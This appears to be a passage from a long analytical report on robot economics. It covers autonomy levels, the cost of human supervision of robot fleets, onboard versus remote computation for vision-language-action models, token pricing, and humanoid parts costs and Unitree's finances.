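|---|---|---|
| 0: Scripted motion | Repeat programmed movements in a place where nothing changes | Standard in car and electronics factories |
| 1: Intelligent pick and place | Recognise items in varied positions and pick them up from a fixed spot | Parcel sorting, with growing use in warehouses |
| 2: Autonomous mobility | Find its way through unfamiliar places and over varied ground | Early production use for inspection |
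| 3: Low-skill manipulation | Do basic manual tasks where mistakes are not critical | Early pilots in kitchens, laundries, factories and logistics |
| 4: Force-dependent tasks | Do delicate work that depends on sensing force and weight | Research |

A Level 0 robot is powerful and precise, but it can't adapt if a person walks in front of it, so factories usually fence it off. Level 1 adds sight, so items no longer need to arrive in the same position every time, although a shiny or half-hidden object could easily confuse early versions. Level 2 adds planning and movement through open surroundings, which is enough to inspect a refinery or a construction site because the robot only has to look. At Level 3 the robot also handles varied objects, sometimes while moving around. Level 4 covers jobs for which vision is not enough, such as finding a phone in a pocket or starting a screw on the right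 thread.

GXO's Digit does Level 3 work when it moves totes, though it needs little of Level 2's skill in unfamiliar places. But if the totes always arrive in the same position, a Level 0 machine can transfer them, and if their positions vary, a fixed Level 1 arm might manage. A humanoid can therefore need more autonomy than the job requires, because it has to walk to totes that a conveyor could bring to it.

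The repair job needs almost the whole scale. Finding the boiler is Level 2 work and moving a chair out of the way is Level 3, but freeing the valve is Level 4. *Reverse to Advance* (Qiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how suddenly a robot can fail at Level 4 work. The researchers trained an arm to push a disc over a rod using cameras and the position of its hand, without measuring force. They then tightened the fit by wrapping the rod in layers of paper tape, each a tenth of a millimetre thick. The robot succeeded in 60% of trials with six layers and 30% with seven. With eight, it never succeeded and triggered its safety stop.

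Even a Level 4 robot might not be able to do the repair job. The levels above 2 reflect better handling of objects, so a robot could start a screw perfectly and still be unable to work out why the radiator is cold. The scale also doesn't show how often a robot needs help, which determines the wage bill.

### From failures to wages

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can supervise at once. As Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *FleetScape*, explain, researchers estimate it from how long a robot works and how long a person spends interacting with it. If T is the time between the starts of successive interventions on one robot, and S is the time each intervention takes, then

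maximum fan-out = T / S

Each robot takes up S of the supervisor's time in every period T, so the supervisor has no time left with T/S robots.

If a robot tries to lift, carry and release 60 totes an hour and succeeds 98% of the time, it fails 60 × 0.02 = 1.2 times an hour, or once every 50 minutes. If each failure takes two minutes of a person's time, one person can serve at most 50 / 2 = 25 robots.

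The supervision cost per robot-hour is the supervisor's hourly wage divided by the number of robots supervised. At $30 an hour and 25 robots, that is $1.20. The table shows how the success rate and the length of a rescue affect the maximum fan-out and the cost, still at 60 cycles an hour. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the average recovery time for warehouse picking robots at six minutes between 2015 and 2022, when a worker often had to pause the whole line to reach the arm safely.

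| Success rate | Failures per hour | Two-minute rescue | Six-minute rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3 | 10 robots, $3.00 | 3.3 robots, $9.00 |
| 98% | 1.2 | 25 robots, $1.20 | 8.3 robots, $3.60 |
| 99% | 0.6 | 50 robots, $0.60 | 17 robots, $1.80 |
| 99.9% | 0.06 | 500 robots, $0.06 | 167 robots, $0.18 |

At 98% success, cutting each rescue from six minutes to two saves $2.40 per robot-hour. With two-minute rescues, raising success from 98% to 99% saves only 60 cents, and raising it to 99.9% saves another 54 cents. For a buyer whose robots already succeed 98% of the time, making them easier to restart may be the better investment. But wages are only part of the cost of a failure. If one dropped tote stops a conveyor that serves twenty people, the lost output could easily cost more than the rescue.

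### Why one person cannot serve 25 robots

The maximum is achievable only if robots fail in turn, each one stopping just as the supervisor finishes with the last, but real failures bunch together. A standard queueing model gives a rough estimate of the resulting delays, if failures occur at random and rescues vary in length around an average of two minutes. One person looking after 12 of the robots in the example is busy a little under half the time, and a stopped robot waits about 1.4 minutes for help. With 25 robots, the average wait is about seven minutes, so a robot that needs a two-minute rescue is stopped for about nine minutes in total. Each robot then loses about 16% of its time, compared with 4% if help were always immediate.

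A buyer therefore has to balance supervisors' wages against robots' idle time. Giving each supervisor 12 robots instead of 25 raises the supervision cost from $1.20 to $2.50 per robot-hour but cuts the time lost to stoppages to under 7%. Two supervisors sharing a larger group would do better than two working separately, because whichever one is free could answer the next alert.

A supervisor's attention may limit how many robots they can oversee before their time does. Xu and colleagues asked six professional drone pilots to supervise simulated building inspections through a mixed-reality headset, with fleets of up to 15 drones. The pilots could control 5 to 10 drones while keeping track of what was happening. With more, they mostly stopped following the mission and just reacted to problems. Six pilots is a small sample and a drone is not a humanoid, so the range may not carry over. The change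 in how the pilots worked matters more to a buyer, because a supervisor who only reacts to alerts won't notice problems that don't trigger one.

Better robots can make this worse. Xu and colleagues describe the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people who have had little to do are slow to step in when needed. At 99.9% success, the robot in the example would fail about once every 17 hours, so its supervisor might go two shifts without intervening and then have two minutes to understand what went wrong. Aurora tries to keep its remote specialists attentive during their 12-hour shifts. According to Interiano, it restricts personal devices and irrelevant conversation in their workspace and tells them to leave their workstations during breaks. Someone else has to cover those breaks, which adds to the wage bill.

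People also differ in when they step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people identical recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels and let each of them intervene once per tunnel. Novices intervened earlier than people with more experience, who gave the robot more time to solve the problem itself. Only five participants counted as experienced, but the result makes sense. If an inexperienced supervisor steps in twice as often as necessary, the maximum in the example falls from 25 robots to 12.5.

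Jiang and colleagues conclude that supervisors need both robots that request help and the freedom to intervene without being asked. If robots request help, nobody has to watch them all, but this only works when a robot detects that it is stuck. A robot that puts a tote on the wrong conveyor and walks away without detecting the mistake won't ask for help.

### Supervision in practice

Zhai and colleagues' HELP system uses two people to supervise twelve robots. A teleoperator sits at a desk with a virtual-reality headset and takes control of whichever robot needs a demonstration. A floor operator walks among the robots, puts objects back in place and uses a portable keyboard to call for a takeover. A separate AI model also predicts when a takeover is needed. This way, the skilled teleoperator never has to get up to retrieve a fallen object.

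That is six robots per person, or $5 per robot-hour at a $30 wage. The robots reached success rates of 80% to 95% on four tasks. At 60 cycles an hour and two minutes a rescue, the formula would allow between 2.5 and 10 robots per person, so six roughly fits. But HELP is a system for training robots, and the floor operator deliberately sets up situations in which they tend to fail because those produce the most useful data. A finished fleet doing routine work should need less help.

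Qiao and colleagues' *Reverse to Advance* suggests a much lower cost, though on weaker evidence. Their robot arm practised a hard task, such as putting a disc on a rod, then did the reverse to set up the next attempt. A person helped only when this automatic reset failed. In four runs of 17 to 41 minutes, one for each task, the person spent 21 to 45 seconds per run helping. Qiao and colleagues calculate that ten robots would therefore occupy 8.5% to 30.8% of one person's time, depending on the task. That would cost about $0.26 to $0.92 per robot-hour if the person had other useful work for the rest of the hour.

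Nobody tested this by running ten robots at once, and Qiao and colleagues note that their averages don't cover simultaneous alerts or waiting times. The measured times also look too short for a warehouse. The disc robot's resets failed about a fifth of the time. If that rate held over the run's 60 practice episodes, the robot needed about 12 rescues, and 21 seconds would allow less than two seconds for each. The figure probably leaves out the time it takes to notice a stopped robot and walk to it. The robots were also still failing 30% of their attempts at the hard tasks when training ended. The automatic reset could clear up after such a failure during practice, but in paid work somebody would have to finish the job.

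Driverless taxis have the best ratio of machines to remote staff in everyday commercial use. Waymo's latest official figure is about 70 remote-assistance agents on duty at any one time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, which costs about $0.70 per vehicle-hour at a $30 hourly wage. The ratio is lower when some of the fleet is parked. Waymo also reported more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 2,400 an hour, so agents who were never idle could spend an average of at most about 1.8 minutes on each ride.

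These figures don't show how often the cars need help. All seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey's office how often their remote staff step in, so an outsider cannot calculate T or S for any of them. A staffing ratio may also reflect regulation as much as technology. According to Human Progress, China long required roughly one remote operator for every three driverless vehicles, partly to protect taxi drivers' jobs, and has since loosened the rule. At $30 an hour, one operator for three vehicles would cost $10 per vehicle-hour, even if the vehicles rarely needed help.

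| Arrangement | Robots per person | Cost per robot-hour at $30 | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted factory robots (Knuhtsen and colleagues) | 12–20 | $1.50–$2.50 | Stays on site and fixes faults |
| Robots in training (Zhai and colleagues) | 6 | $5.00 | Takes over remotely or resets the scene |
| Driverless taxis (Waymo) | About 43 | $0.70 | Answers the car's requests for advice |
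| China's former rule (Human Progress) | About 3 | $10.00 | Acts as remote safety operator |

The factory robots have no autonomy, yet each technician looks after more of them than a person does in HELP, because engineers made the site predictable. A high ratio of robots to people can therefore reflect either capable robots or undemanding surroundings, so a buyer should ask which explains an advertised ratio.

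The taxi ratio is also a poor guide to robots that handle objects. When a car can't proceed on its own, it can often stop and wait for information, such as whether a road is closed. If a robot drops a tote behind a conveyor, information may not be enough, and someone may have to pick the tote up. Warehouses usually have people nearby who can do that in a few minutes.

A repair robot is often alone in the building, so a person has to travel there to give physical help. Suppose the robot needs ten minutes of remote advice per hour of work, which costs $5. Suppose also that visits last two hours, and that on one visit in ten a person has to drive over and finish the job, which takes 90 minutes. These trips add $2.25 per robot-hour, bringing the cost of human help to $7.25, and one person can support about four robots at most. If half the visits require a trip, the cost rises to $16.25 per robot-hour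 and one person can support fewer than two robots.

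## Deciding where the mind runs, and what it costs

Human help is expensive, so the owner of a repair robot would like the robot to do more of its own thinking. The computer that does this thinking can be inside the robot, elsewhere on the same site, or in a distant data centre. The best place depends on how much computation human-level cognition takes and how soon the robot needs each answer.

### Training a mind or copying one

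One route to human-level cognition is to train a model on data until it performs well enough, as developers did with GPT-6 Astra and the VLA models. The other is whole brain emulation, in which a computer reproduces a brain's inner workings closely enough to behave as the brain does, and for the same reasons. In theory, an emulation of an adult would already have an adult's common sense, so nobody would have to work out how to teach it common sense through training.

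Brain emulation is far from ready to run a robot. Researchers would have to map a brain's wiring, record how its neurons behave and build a working model from both. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al.) found complete wiring maps only for small animals such as a roundworm and the fruit fly. The largest detailed maps of mouse and human brain each covered about a cubic millimetre, and people had fully checked only 104 neurons among the roughly 16,000 cells in the human sample. A scan of a whole human brain would fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives (two zettabytes). Nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and researchers still cannot reliably work out from the wiring how the neurons behave. Some teams had run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but with simplified neurons and mainly to test the hardware.

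The remaining option is a trained model, which takes far more computation to train than to run once. The researcher Joseph Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture and needed about 10¹⁹ to train. But a developer can spread the training cost over every copy of the model, while the running cost recurs for every hour that each robot uses it.

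### Estimating the brain's computation

The brain still helps us estimate how much computing power would be enough. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) found it plausible that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers) a second would suffice. He thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, and put the chance that a machine needs more than 10²¹ at under 10%. He consulted more than 30 experts, but stressed that neuroscientists have not reached a consensus.

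The range comes mainly from counting signals between neurons. In a summary of the work, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith starts with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and assumes that each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second

If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Modelling how each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons decides whether to fire gives the same range, at 100 to 1,000,000 operations a second per neuron. Carlsmith assumes that learning fits within this budget and that other signalling in the brain, such as slower chemical signals, adds little. Both assumptions could be wrong, and one detailed network model of a single neuron could imply about 10²¹ operations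 a second for the whole brain.

His second method takes the computation needed to roughly imitate one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole. Moravec estimated that the retina's work takes 10⁹ calculations a second, which gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. But the retina does more than the edge and motion detection Moravec assumed, and newer neural networks that predict its output imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the whole brain. These two results barely narrow the range, because they differ by up to eight orders of magnitude and the retina may not be typical of the brain.

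A third method sets an upper limit using the brain's energy supply and Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Carlsmith also briefly suggests estimating from the amount of communication inside the brain. None of the methods finds the minimum computing power needed. He compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an existing bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough but not whether a better design would need fewer.

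### Why operations per second are not enough

By this measure, a robot could already carry enough computing power. Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor, a computer board small enough to fit in a robot, can perform about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about 10¹⁵ on 4-bit numbers, according to the specifications in *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026). The 4-bit rate is about what Carlsmith thought would probably be enough, although 4-bit arithmetic is much less precise.

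But the Thor board has only 128 GB of memory. Carlsmith's estimates assume that a computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough to keep its processor busy, so he warns against using them to decide which computers would suffice. For example, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simple neurons takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second, which Thor could supply, and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, which is 8 to 16 times what it has. For a human brain, storing one byte per synapse would take 100 to 1,000 terabytes, the memory of roughly 800 to 8,000 boards.

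A trained model does not have to store anything for each synapse in a brain, so it may need much less memory. It still has to keep its parameters in memory and move them to the processor every time it uses them. On a robot, moving them often takes longer than the arithmetic.

### Calculating the delay

Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, turned this into a calculator called VLA-Perf. It divides a model into blocks, such as a layer of a neural network, and gives each block the larger of two times:

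time for a block = max(operations / processor speed, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the memory can deliver each second. The processor can calculate while more data arrives, so only the longer of the calculation and delivery times counts. VLA-Perf adds up the times for the blocks and then adds any network delay, which is the signal's travel time plus the message size divided by the connection's speed.

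The VLA model π₀ (pi-zero), for example, has a network of 0.4 billion parameters for images, one of 2 billion for language and one of 0.3 billion for movement. The movement network starts with random numbers and refines them in ten passes into a plan of 50 short actions. At two bytes each, its parameters take up 0.59 GB of memory, so reading them for all ten passes moves 5.9 GB. VLA-Perf assumes that Thor's memory delivers 270 GB a second, so this takes 22 milliseconds.

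The arithmetic is much quicker. Each pass takes roughly two operations per parameter for each of the 50 actions, so ten passes need about 2.9 × 10¹¹ operations. VLA-Perf lists Thor at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which means the arithmetic takes less than a millisecond. A processor twice as fast would therefore save little time, but doubling the memory speed would nearly halve the total.

With other data movement included, VLA-Perf gives about 26 milliseconds for the movement network, 20 for the language network and 6 for the images. The total is about 53 milliseconds, or 19 complete calls a second. Jiang and colleagues treat 10 a second as acceptable for a robot, so π₀ is fast enough in theory.

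### Measured delays

The calculation gives a best case because it assumes software uses the hardware perfectly. Carefully tuned software for π₀ on a desktop graphics card, the RTX 4090, reached 73% to 83% of the predicted speed. Ordinary software can be far slower. In *EagleVLA*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured 448 milliseconds for π₀ on Thor, more than eight times VLA-Perf's estimate. For the successor model π₀.₅, they cut the delay from 458 to 133 milliseconds without changing the model's calculations, partly by keeping intermediate results in the graphics processor's own memory.

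VLA-HWBench (Xu et al., October 2026) timed 18 openly available VLA models on Thor. Before any optional tuning, a call took between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds. The number of parameters explained only 9% of the variation in call time, which depended more on how many times some part of the model had to run to produce its actions.

For example, GR00T N1.7 and VLA-0 have 3.1 and 3.8 billion parameters, but VLA-0 was 53 times slower. GR00T N1.7 produces a whole sequence of actions in a few passes, while VLA-0 writes out each movement as numbers, one token (a word, part of a word or a similar unit) at a time. A call to VLA-0 took 208 tokens at about 30 milliseconds each. The memory formula predicts about 27 milliseconds per token for a model of that size, so even software without special tuning can come close to the limit when a model writes text.

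Xu and colleagues also cut π₀.₅'s latency from 318 to 44 milliseconds with better software and 4-bit weights. The result is lower than VLA-Perf's estimate for π₀, partly because 4-bit weights are a quarter of the size and partly because the test used fewer images and actions.

A slow model can plan many actions at once, so the robot keeps moving while the model computes the next plan. Ten of the 19 set-ups in VLA-HWBench produced actions fast enough to keep up with a controller that executes 20 a second. But a robot that plans ahead this way is acting on an old picture. Yang and colleagues tested this with a robot that folded cloth. With a desktop RTX 4090, it folded the cloth in seven of ten attempts. With a slower onboard computer, the Jetson Orin, and the simplest way of planning ahead, it failed all ten. When they added a small network that predicted how the scene would change during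 the delay, the robot succeeded in eight of ten attempts on the Orin. Ten attempts is a small sample, and a cloth is easier to predict than a person who walks into the aisle.

### Fitting a human-level model on the board

The π₀ model can pick up a tote but cannot work out why a radiator is cold. Nobody knows how large a model would need to be to match a competent repairer, so this section uses a large current model, Mistral Large 4, as a stand-in. It has about 1.05 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token.

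At one byte per parameter, the weights need about 1,050 GB, more than eight times Thor's memory. Even if they fitted, Thor would have to read 49 GB for each token, which would take 0.18 seconds at the 273 GB a second that Xu and colleagues list for the board. The robot could therefore produce between five and six tokens a second. A 300-token chain of reasoning about a seized valve would take 54 seconds, which might be tolerable before the robot starts work but not during a leak.

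Smaller models change the result a good deal. The last three rows of the table use illustrative model sizes, and the times are the data read divided by 273 GB a second.

| Model | Memory for weights | Read per token | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4, one byte per parameter | 1,050 GB (does not fit) | 49 GB | 180 ms |
| Mistral Large 4, half a byte | 525 GB (does not fit) | 24.5 GB | 90 ms |
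| 70 billion parameters, all active, half a byte | 35 GB | 35 GB | 128 ms |
| 100 billion parameters, 5 billion active, half a byte | 50 GB | 2.5 GB | 9 ms |
| 8 billion parameters, all active, half a byte | 4 GB | 4 GB | 15 ms |

The 100-billion-parameter model looks the most promising for a robot. It stores more knowledge than the 8-billion-parameter model and still produces more than 100 tokens a second, because it reads only a small part of its weights for each token. The buyer can test on real buildings whether it diagnoses heating faults as well as a repairer. A smaller model probably stores less information about rare boilers, but it could look up the manual. Shrinking the weights to half a byte each may introduce errors, so the buyer should test the compressed version that the robot will run.

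A repair robot is also limited by how much of a visit it can remember. It has to know what it has already tried, and the simplest way is to keep earlier camera images available to the model. Jiang and colleagues estimate that giving π₀ 1,000 past moments would raise its delay on Thor from 53 to 768 milliseconds. At ten moments a second, 1,000 moments cover only 100 seconds. For a two-hour visit, the robot would do better to keep written notes and a few photographs.

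### Robot, server or data centre

A powerful remote computer can answer sooner than a modest one inside the robot, even with the time messages take to travel both ways. VLA-Perf puts the delay for π₀ at 8 milliseconds over fast Wi-Fi to a nearby server with Nvidia's B100, a data-centre processor, and at 28 milliseconds over 5G. A data centre can answer in 23 milliseconds over a good wired link, but a distant one takes 273 over a slow mobile connection. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar but smaller advantage in tests, where Thor's delay was up to about three times that of a server reached over Wi-Fi.

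Moving the computer off the robot also saves its battery. Thor draws 40 to 130 watts, according to Xu and colleagues. Suppose a robot's body draws 300 watts and its battery holds 500 watt-hours. The battery would last 100 minutes without Thor, 88 minutes with Thor at 40 watts and 70 minutes with Thor at 130 watts. With an RTX 4090 at its full 450 watts instead, it would last 40 minutes. Adamopoulos and colleagues cite research in which running the model on board shortened battery life by up to 45%. The percentage lost is greatest for robots whose bodies use little power, so a humanoid that uses hundreds of watts to stand and walk should lose a smaller percentage.

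A server costs less per robot if enough robots use it. In Adamopoulos and colleagues' largest test, a server with four graphics processors ran eight models for up to 64 robots and answered 98% of requests on time. A $60,000 server shared by 64 robots would cost about $940 per robot. If a board for one robot cost $4,000, the server would be cheaper for more than 15 robots, though a careful owner would also buy a spare server. With 2% of answers late, a robot that makes two requests a second would get a late answer about every 25 seconds, so it needs enough movement planned ahead to cover the delay.

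Data centres make very large models affordable in a similar way. Six B100 processors would have enough memory for Mistral Large 4, and even one can read 49 GB in about 6 milliseconds. Reserving six for a robot that sends a request every few minutes would be wasteful. A data centre can instead process many customers' requests together, so that each reading of the weights helps produce tokens for several customers, rather than one token for one user as it would on a robot.

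The strongest argument for onboard computing is that a robot with its own model can keep working when the network fails, whereas a failed server could stop all 64 robots at once. A warehouse owner can reduce that risk with a second server and good Wi-Fi, because the robots never leave the site. A repair company can't control the signal in a tenant's basement, and some tenants may object to a robot sending pictures of their home to a data centre.

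| | On the robot | Server on the site | Data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated delay for π₀ | 53 ms | 8 ms over fast Wi-Fi | 23 to 273 ms |
| Battery | Board draws 40 to 130 W | Small drain from the radio | Small drain from the radio |
| Cost | One board for each robot | Shared by the robots on site | Payment for use |
| If the network fails | Robot carries on | Every robot on the site loses the model | Robot loses the model |

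Lunar rovers face an extreme version of the basement problem, because signal delay and terrain that blocks signals rule out continuous control from Earth. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (Huang and Gao, 2026) presents a model for a simulated rover with limited onboard computing. The model chooses a path and predicts how far the rover can safely drive before it needs to look again, so the model runs less often on open ground than near hazards. A repair robot could save power in a similar way by running its model less often while it walks down an empty corridor.

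### Splitting the mind

The buyer can run different parts of the mind in different places. Balance control has to run on the robot, since even a brief loss of connection could make it fall. The slow reasoning model is the easiest part to move off the robot, since a repairer can often wait two seconds for advice about what to try next.

Dividing the VLA model itself between a server and the robot is a bad idea. Jiang and colleagues estimated the effect of running π₀'s language network on a server and its movement network on the robot. The server would have to send its intermediate results to the robot before each set of movements, which takes 44 milliseconds over fast Wi-Fi and 258 over 5G. In most cases this is slower than running everything on Thor. It is better to separate the reasoning model from the whole VLA model, because the message between them can be as short as "close the valve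 under the window".

For the totes, it makes sense to run balance control on the robot and the VLA model on a warehouse server. The robot would use a large reasoning model only for unusual problems, such as a leaking tote. If the server stops responding, the robot can put its tote down and stand still.

The repair robot should carry its own VLA model and a small reasoning model, and consult a large model in a data centre when it has a signal. If the connection drops while the robot is loosening a valve, the small model must be able to finish or undo the step, and to shut off the water if something goes wrong. It does not need to diagnose the whole heating system. In a building with no signal, the robot is only as capable as the small model, so the company should check for a signal before sending the robot.

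### Pricing an hour of thought

The cost of the large model depends on how many tokens the robot uses and the price of each:

cost per hour = tokens per hour × price per million tokens / 1,000,000

In *How quickly could robots scale up?* (January 2025), Todd assumed that a person takes in or produces about 300 tokens of text a minute, and that video or cross-checking might require ten times as many. He priced the resulting 180,000 tokens an hour at about $10 using OpenAI's most expensive o1 model, which implies about $56 per million tokens. At $20 per million, the same hour would cost $3.60.

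Todd also assumed that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. If prices had fallen at the same rate, the same thinking would have cost about $1.50 an hour by October 2026, or $8 per million tokens. A price of $20 could therefore buy a better model than o1. The fall applies to a fixed level of ability, though, and a repair company may keep paying for the newest model because it makes fewer mistakes.

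The number of tokens is less certain than the price. In VLA-Perf's example, one small camera image becomes 256 tokens, so one look through three cameras takes 768. Todd's 180,000 tokens an hour would allow about 234 looks, or one every 15 seconds, with nothing left for reasoning. That rate is plenty for supervising a slow repair but far too slow for guiding a hand. The table shows the cost of several ways of using the large model, all at $20 per million tokens.

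| Use of the large model | Tokens an hour | Cost an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Totes: two unusual problems, 5,000 tokens each | 10,000 | $0.20 |
| Todd's assumption | 180,000 | $3.60 |
| Repair: a question every ten seconds, 2,000 tokens each | 720,000 | $14.40 |
| Three cameras, one look a second | 2.8 million | $55 |
| Three cameras, five looks a second | 13.8 million | $276 |

Using a single price per token overstates some of these costs, because providers usually charge less for tokens that a model reads than for those it writes. Suppose each question in the repair example contains 1,700 tokens of images and notes and gets a 300-token answer. If reading costs $4 per million tokens and writing costs $20, the hourly cost falls from $14.40 to about $4.60. But a model that reasons at length before answering can easily write several thousand tokens, and each extra 1,000 per question would add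 $7.20 an hour.

Processing images continuously is much cheaper on the robot. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a board that draws 130 watts uses just over one cent of electricity an hour, however many images it processes. The owner still has to buy the board and accept a shorter battery life. A small onboard model can then process images continuously and send the large model only the few it needs.

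More thought can also cover its cost by saving people's time. In the earlier repair example, a better model that cut the share of visits needing a person on site from half to one in ten would be worth up to $9 an hour more than the old one. It would save much less if, with the old model, the robot usually found the fault but needed a person to turn the valve.

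## Pricing the body and finding its physical limits

The onboard computer that runs a robot's models is one of the smaller costs of its body. The joints cost far more, and they also determine how much the robot can carry and how long it can work before it overheats.

### Parts, production and price

The "cost" of a humanoid can mean three amounts. The bill of materials is the total cost of the parts. Production cost adds the labour and factory overheads of turning them into a working robot. The selling price also has to cover research, marketing and support, and usually some profit.

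The gaps between them can be large. Unitree (宇树科技), the Chinese company that makes the G1 humanoid, listed on the Shanghai stock exchange in August 2026. Its prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026), gives audited accounts for the whole company, including its robot dogs. Excluding a one-off award of shares to staff, about 40 of every 100 yuan of revenue in 2025 went on making the products, 8 on selling them, 9 on research and 3 on administration. Most of the remaining 40 was profit before tax.

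### The bill of materials

The consulting firm McKinsey estimates that the parts of a typical humanoid cost $30,000 to $150,000. The table applies the percentages in McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* to both ends of that range.

| Parts | Share of the bill | In a $30,000 bill | In a $150,000 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuators | 40–60% | $12,000–18,000 | $60,000–90,000 |
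| Sensors | 10–20% | $3,000–6,000 | $15,000–30,000 |
| Computers and control electronics | 10–15% | $3,000–4,500 | $15,000–22,500 |
| Frame and other structure | 5–10% | $1,500–3,000 | $7,500–15,000 |
| Battery | 5–10% | $1,500–3,000 | $7,500–15,000 |

Cooling, wiring and other small items make up the rest. Hands have no separate row because their motors and sensors are usually counted in the first two. Hands can account for most of a robot's actuators. Tesla's Optimus has 28 in its body and another 50 in its latest hands.

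McKinsey's range is an outside estimate and looks too high for some current Chinese robots. Gonzales (2026), in *How Much Does a Humanoid Robot Cost?*, notes that Goldman Sachs gave the same range in 2024, though for manufacturing cost. Gonzales also found Unitree's full-size H2 selling for $29,900 in August 2026. Unless Unitree sells the H2 at a loss, the robot's parts must cost less than the bottom of McKinsey's range.

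Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki (2026), in *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics*, give a still lower estimate for the smaller G1, with a bill of materials of $8,976. The article is from the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose analysts examined the robot's design and asked manufacturers and buyers about each component. Their figure is also an outside estimate, but it is for one particular robot.

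Part of the gap comes from what the G1 lacks. It is medium-sized with weak arms, so it can use smaller motors, and critics complain that it has no proper hands. Its type of gearing can also be up to 80% cheaper than the precision gears in many other humanoids.

The rest comes from where and how Unitree buys and makes its parts. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that components in China can cost 20% to 40% less than Western equivalents, and that Unitree makes its own motors for as little as 30% to 40% of the Western cost. According to ECNS's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026), the company develops and makes more than 90% of its core components itself.

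A discount of 20% to 40% would still leave a $30,000 bill at $18,000 to $24,000, so the smaller body, simpler gears and in-house parts must explain much of the remaining difference. A repair robot would lose some of these savings because it needs strong arms and good hands. It would also need a better computer, and adding the $4,000 board from the earlier example would raise the G1's estimated bill by 45%.

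### Checking the estimate against Unitree's filings

We can check these estimates against Unitree's filings. The 2023 production cost and the prices below, except for 2025, come from ECNS, and the 2023 and 2024 sales come from Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*. The 2025 price is humanoid revenue of 868 million yuan divided by 5,500 robots, both from 张 (2026), in *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至*. The gross margin, the share of the price left after production cost, comes from 郑 (2026), in *宇树科技IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*. The 2024 and 2025 production costs are calculated from the price and the margin. Dollar amounts assume 6.8 yuan to the dollar.

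| Year | Humanoids | Average price | Average production cost | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 593,000 yuan ($87,000) | 73,200 yuan ($10,800) | 87.67% |
| 2024 | 410 | 260,000 yuan ($38,000) | About 80,000 yuan ($11,800) | 69.26% |
| 2025 | Over 5,500 | About 158,000 yuan ($23,000) | About 58,000 yuan ($8,500) | 63.18% |

Unitree's average production cost of $8,500 per humanoid in 2025 is slightly below SemiAnalysis's figure of $8,976 for the G1's parts alone, even though Unitree's figure includes assembly. This is probably because the average also covers Unitree's other humanoids, including the small R1, which sells from $4,900. The two figures are close enough to make a parts cost of roughly $9,000 for the G1 believable.

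Unitree's average price fell by 73% in two years, but its production cost fell by only about 21%. Most of the price cut therefore came out of its margin, which had been extraordinarily high on the first five robots. It cannot keep cutting prices this way for long. A machine-written summary in IT之家's *宇树科技上市后首份财报公布* (2026) puts the company's overall margin at about 54% for the first nine months of 2026, down from 60% in 2025. Research spending also rose to 19.1% of revenue in the third quarter, according to The Standard's *Unitree's quarterly revenue surges 70pc in test for China's robotics sector*.

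Prices for the same model can also differ widely. Gonzales found the G1 listed at $13,500, while Knuhtsen and colleagues give a price of $27,300 before tax and mention deals under $20,000. These prices probably refer to different versions. Robots already doing factory work, such as Leju's Kuavo humanoids, can cost more. ECNS gives the Kuavo's average 2025 price as 308,100 yuan, or about $45,000.

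### Two ways to build a joint

A designer can drive a joint with a small motor and high-ratio gearing or a large motor and low-ratio gearing. A 100:1 gearbox multiplies the motor's torque roughly a hundredfold, so industrial arms can move car bodies with modest motors.

Many humanoids get these high ratios from strain-wave gears, in which a thin, flexible toothed cup bends as it turns inside a rigid ring. The gears are compact and precise but hard to make. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a process of about 13 steps, including cutting accurate to a few thousandths of a millimetre and hours of heat treatment so that the metal can flex. The Chinese maker Leaderdrive sometimes charges a third of what Japan's Harmonic Drive does, but many in the industry think its gears are still less reliable after more than 20 years of work.

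Unitree chose large motors with low-ratio planetary gears (usually below 20:1), in which several small gears circle a central one. Many factories can cut these gears on ordinary machines. Unitree can get a sample of a redesigned actuator within weeks, while a Western company may wait three months or more for a custom motor and gearbox. Low-ratio gears are also more efficient, at 95% to 98%, compared with 85% to 90% for strain-wave gears.

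Like other low-geared joints, Unitree's yield on impact, but the motor has to supply nearly all of the torque itself.

### Heat

A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, but the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current. Ignoring friction in the gears,

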